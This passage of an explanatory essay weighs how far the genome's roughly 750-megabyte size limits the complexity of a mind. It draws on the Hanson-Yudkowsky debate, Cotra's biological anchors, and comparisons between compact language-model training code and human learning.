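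This mechanism needs no separate oxygen detector, and the essay suggests that it would work equally well for finding food. A genome of about a megabyte has little room for clearly separate parts that each do one job. The essay concludes that some of the best designs may be too strange for a rational designer to think of, and that only long experimentation will find them.

The comparison with Word is a little unfair because programmers rarely try to make software as short as possible. When they do, they can be very good at it. The first-person shooter *.kkrieger*, for example, fits in under 100 kilobytes because it generates its detailed images from short instructions.

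An engineer also doesn't have to find the version that evolution produced. Padding a working program with k bits that do nothing gives 2<sup>k</sup> longer programs that work, and there may be many other long versions with clearly separated parts, some of which could be much easier to invent. Compression is therefore a serious obstacle to reading the brain's design out of the genome, but a smaller one to building a mind some other way.

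Azerbayev (2022) uses the term "legibility hypothesis" for the assumption that the genome's algorithm for general intelligence is clear enough for a person to deduce and reverse-engineer. In Azerbayev's imaginary dialogue, Gottfried accepts the hypothesis and expects artificial general intelligence to require a deep conceptual breakthrough. Edmund rejects it and puts his faith in training ever larger neural networks. They could disagree about this while accepting the same estimate of the genome's size.

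A commenter on *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate* similarly thinks that one megabyte containing 1,000 deep insights would be harder to understand than a petabyte of parts descriptions with only ten such insights. The number of bytes limits how much there is to understand, but some bytes take far more effort to understand than others.

### Architecture or content

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson have disagreed about whether a mind's power comes mainly from a compact architecture or from a large stock of content. They debated this on a blog in 2008 and at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011. They wanted to know whether one small team could suddenly build an AI that outcompeted everyone else, which would be more likely if building one took only a few insights.

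In the *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*, Yudkowsky says that at least 90% of the genome's 750 megabytes is junk. The rest has to serve the whole body, so he thinks the brain is not very complicated compared with Windows Vista. He estimates that building a mind will take about ten more major insights, definitely not one or a thousand, and probably not a hundred.

Yudkowsky bases his figure of ten big ideas on his reading about what cognitive science already understands, not on the genome, and he calls this part of his case intuitive. A 25-megabyte description of the brain could contain ten big ideas and many details, or a million separate tricks of 25 bytes each. Hanson's view that the brain contains millions of algorithms is therefore compatible with even a very small genome.

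Hanson compares a mind to New York. Someone could build a better-planned city in the desert, but few people would move there, because a city's strength comes from many people doing many specific things. He also cites the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, whose program Eurisko could modify itself but soon ran out of improvements. Lenat concluded that it had too little knowledge, and started Cyc, a huge hand-built collection of common-sense knowledge. Yudkowsky answers that years of adding knowledge to Cyc had not produced the takeoff Lenat hoped for.

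Yudkowsky's best evidence is the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Chimpanzee brains have almost the same areas as ours, and he thinks the five million years since our lineages split were too little time for evolution to add much complex machinery. Yet chimpanzees do no science, so a small change in architecture seems to have had an enormous effect. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson replies that the key human advantage was accumulating insights through culture. He thinks culture brings only minor benefits until a species has enough support for it, such as language. He accepts that something important changed between apes and humans, but doubts that many more changes of that kind remain to be found.

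If a small genetic change made culture possible, both men could be right about the past. The size of the genome limits how large that change could be, but not how much people learned afterwards.

A reply under MinibearRex's *[SEQ RERUN] I Heart CYC*, which reposted one of Hanson's 2008 essays, argues against Lenat from the size of the genome. It says that people learn almost everything they know from a starting set of instructions smaller than existing software, so a learner shouldn't need much knowledge at the start. If existing architectures were good enough, the reply suggests, AI systems probably learned slowly because their computers were too weak. This is a good objection to writing all the knowledge by hand, but it doesn't show that a mind can do without that knowledge.

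Another participant in the online discussion separated these issues by asking how much code someone must write for a system that reaches human-level thinking when it gets about as much sensory input and interaction as a child. The environment can then be arbitrarily complex, because the programmer doesn't have to write it. But the question also needs a limit on computing time, since a very short program with unlimited time could search through all possible minds.

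### The genome anchor

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, used biological quantities to forecast when companies could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with effects comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution. Two of her estimates, which she called anchors, involve computation that the genome's length doesn't measure. The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain does while a person grows up, about 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The evolution anchor uses the computation done by animals' nervous systems throughout their evolution, about 10<sup>41</sup> operations. By these estimates, evolving the human brain took about 10<sup>17</sup> times as much computation as one brain does while a person grows up.

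The genome anchor lies between them, at roughly 10<sup>33</sup> operations. It treats training as a search for something like a genome, so the trained model would have about as many parameters as the genome has bytes, or 750 million. It would also do as much computing per second as a brain. A single training example could involve years of experience, because evolution tests a genome by how a whole life turns out. Cotra gave this anchor a weight of only 10% in her forecast.

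There is no strong reason to match one parameter to one byte. A parameter can hold more or less than eight bits of useful information, and most of the genome's bytes don't seem to matter. Counting only functional DNA would reduce the number of parameters about tenfold.

The imagined model is also unlike ordinary neural networks. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, it would use each of its 750 million parameters more than a million times a second. A typical language model uses each parameter at most about once for every word or word fragment it processes. The g-networks of Shuvaev and colleagues are a closer match, since they reuse a few parameters to generate many connections. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, twice as many as the genome has bytes, so having that many parameters is not enough for human intelligence.

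Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach in 2021, arguing that the amount of computation used by evolution or a brain is little evidence of how much a different method would need. This is a fair objection to treating the anchors as precise estimates. But they can still show that computing requirements people tend to group together differ by many orders of magnitude.

In his 2026 review of the forecast, *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, the writer Scott Alexander credits Cotra with foreseeing that larger models and more computing would drive progress, but thinks her central date for artificial general intelligence, in the 2050s, is no longer plausible. He writes that most current estimates range from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

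A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* quotes his explanation that Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and how much computing each dollar would buy, but badly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. She had assumed roughly 30% a year, and the actual rate was 200%. After six years of 30% annual improvement, the same result takes about a fifth as much computing. At 200%, it takes less than 1/700 as much, which would have reduced the genome anchor's 10<sup>33</sup> operations to about 10<sup>30</sup>.

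The error shows that the difficulty of building a mind depends heavily on which algorithms people have found, and the genome's size gives no information about that. Because the error affected all the anchors, it doesn't show whether the genome was a good guide to the number of parameters.

### Language models as a test case

The code that trains a large language model can be small compared with what the model learns. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, released nanochat, a program that trains a small chatbot from scratch. It has about 8,300 lines of code, or a third of a megabyte. It relies on much larger software libraries, but the core of the method is short even without them. Karpathy's earlier project llm.c trains a version of GPT-2 with about 1,000 lines of ordinary C.

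A large model's weights take up far more space. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters. Its developers trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The table sets rough sizes for language models beside the estimates for people given earlier:

| | Language model | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the learner | 0.33 megabytes (nanochat) | Up to 764 megabytes of DNA, plus whatever the egg and womb add |
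| Raw input | 62 terabytes of text, at four bytes per token | 53 petabytes over 20 years |
| Storage for what it learns | 1 terabyte of weights, at one byte each | 125 megabytes by memory tests, 59 terabytes by synapse strengths |

Kimi K2's own training code is longer than nanochat's, since it has to coordinate many processors, but it would have to be millions of times longer to match the weights. The same kind of sum applies to a trained model as to a mind:

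K(model) ≤ K(training code) + K(training text) + K(random starting values) + c

A short program can generate the starting values, so the text is by far the largest part of the description. The description needn't be much longer than the model's weights, which could be copied directly. The weights take up a terabyte but may hold less information than that. In 2025 John Morris and colleagues estimated that GPT-type models can memorize about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that holds for a model as large as Kimi K2, it could memorize about 450 gigabytes.

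These figures suggest that the experience term is the large one and that the learner can be tiny. They partly support both Hanson and Yudkowsky in their debate. Most of what makes the models useful is content, as Hanson expected, but engineers didn't have to write it in by hand because a compact learner absorbed it from the internet, much as Yudkowsky had imagined.

The short code was hard to find. Researchers worked on neural networks for decades before the transformer, the architecture behind these models, appeared in 2017, and the final code doesn't include their failed attempts. Running the code also takes a lot of computation. Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion of its parameters for each token, and training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, for a total of 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That is about five times the estimate for a human brain over 20 years.

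But language models don't show whether a short design is enough for a system that learns from a child's input. Researchers who study language learning often take 100 million words as a generous estimate of what a child has heard by the age of 13. Kimi K2 was trained on more than 100,000 times as much text. A child also sees, touches and acts, so the comparison isn't exact, but learning language from so few words may require a longer innate design.

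Language models train on explanations, arguments and corrections that people produced with the help of their innate designs. Some information that a child gets from the genome may therefore reach a model through its training data. Short training code shows that a learner can be small when its input contains so many results of human thinking, but not that the human learner is equally small.

### Evolution and pretraining

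In late 2025 several researchers discussed this comparison in interviews with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Karpathy called pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of internet text, a "crappy evolution". A zebra can run soon after birth, and he thinks this ability must come from built-in circuitry. He thinks pretraining gives a model a similar starting point.

Patel objected that evolution gives people a way of acquiring knowledge, while pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy agreed that the genome cannot store the brain's weights directly and must involve dramatic compression. He said that pretraining both fills the model with facts and develops general ways of solving problems. He would like to keep the problem-solving ability and remove much of the factual knowledge, and thought that a good "cognitive core" might need only about a billion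 parameters. At one byte each, they would take up about a gigabyte, close to the genome's raw size. The match is a coincidence, because the core would be the result of learning, while the genome describes a brain before it has learned.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, used the age of different skills to judge what evolution supplies. Our ancestors saw and moved for hundreds of millions of years, so people could learn quickly in those areas because they inherit a great deal of relevant information. Mathematics and programming are far too recent for that, yet people also learn them from relatively few examples, so he suspects that people have a better general learning algorithm than current AI systems. However, recent skills can draw on older abilities, such as spatial reasoning, so inherited information could still explain some of this quick learning.

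Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who runs Convergent Research, suggested that AI researchers have paid too little attention to the brain's loss functions, the signals that determine what it learns. Language models mostly start with one simple loss function, which rewards predicting the next token. Evolution may have built many, for different brain regions and stages of development. Like Byrnes, whose theory he draws on, Marblestone thinks the learning algorithm itself could be fairly simple, with much of the genome specifying the circuits that steer learning. If he is right, the length of a language model's training code is a poor guide to how much information it takes to specify a human brain, because the code leaves out most of those circuits.
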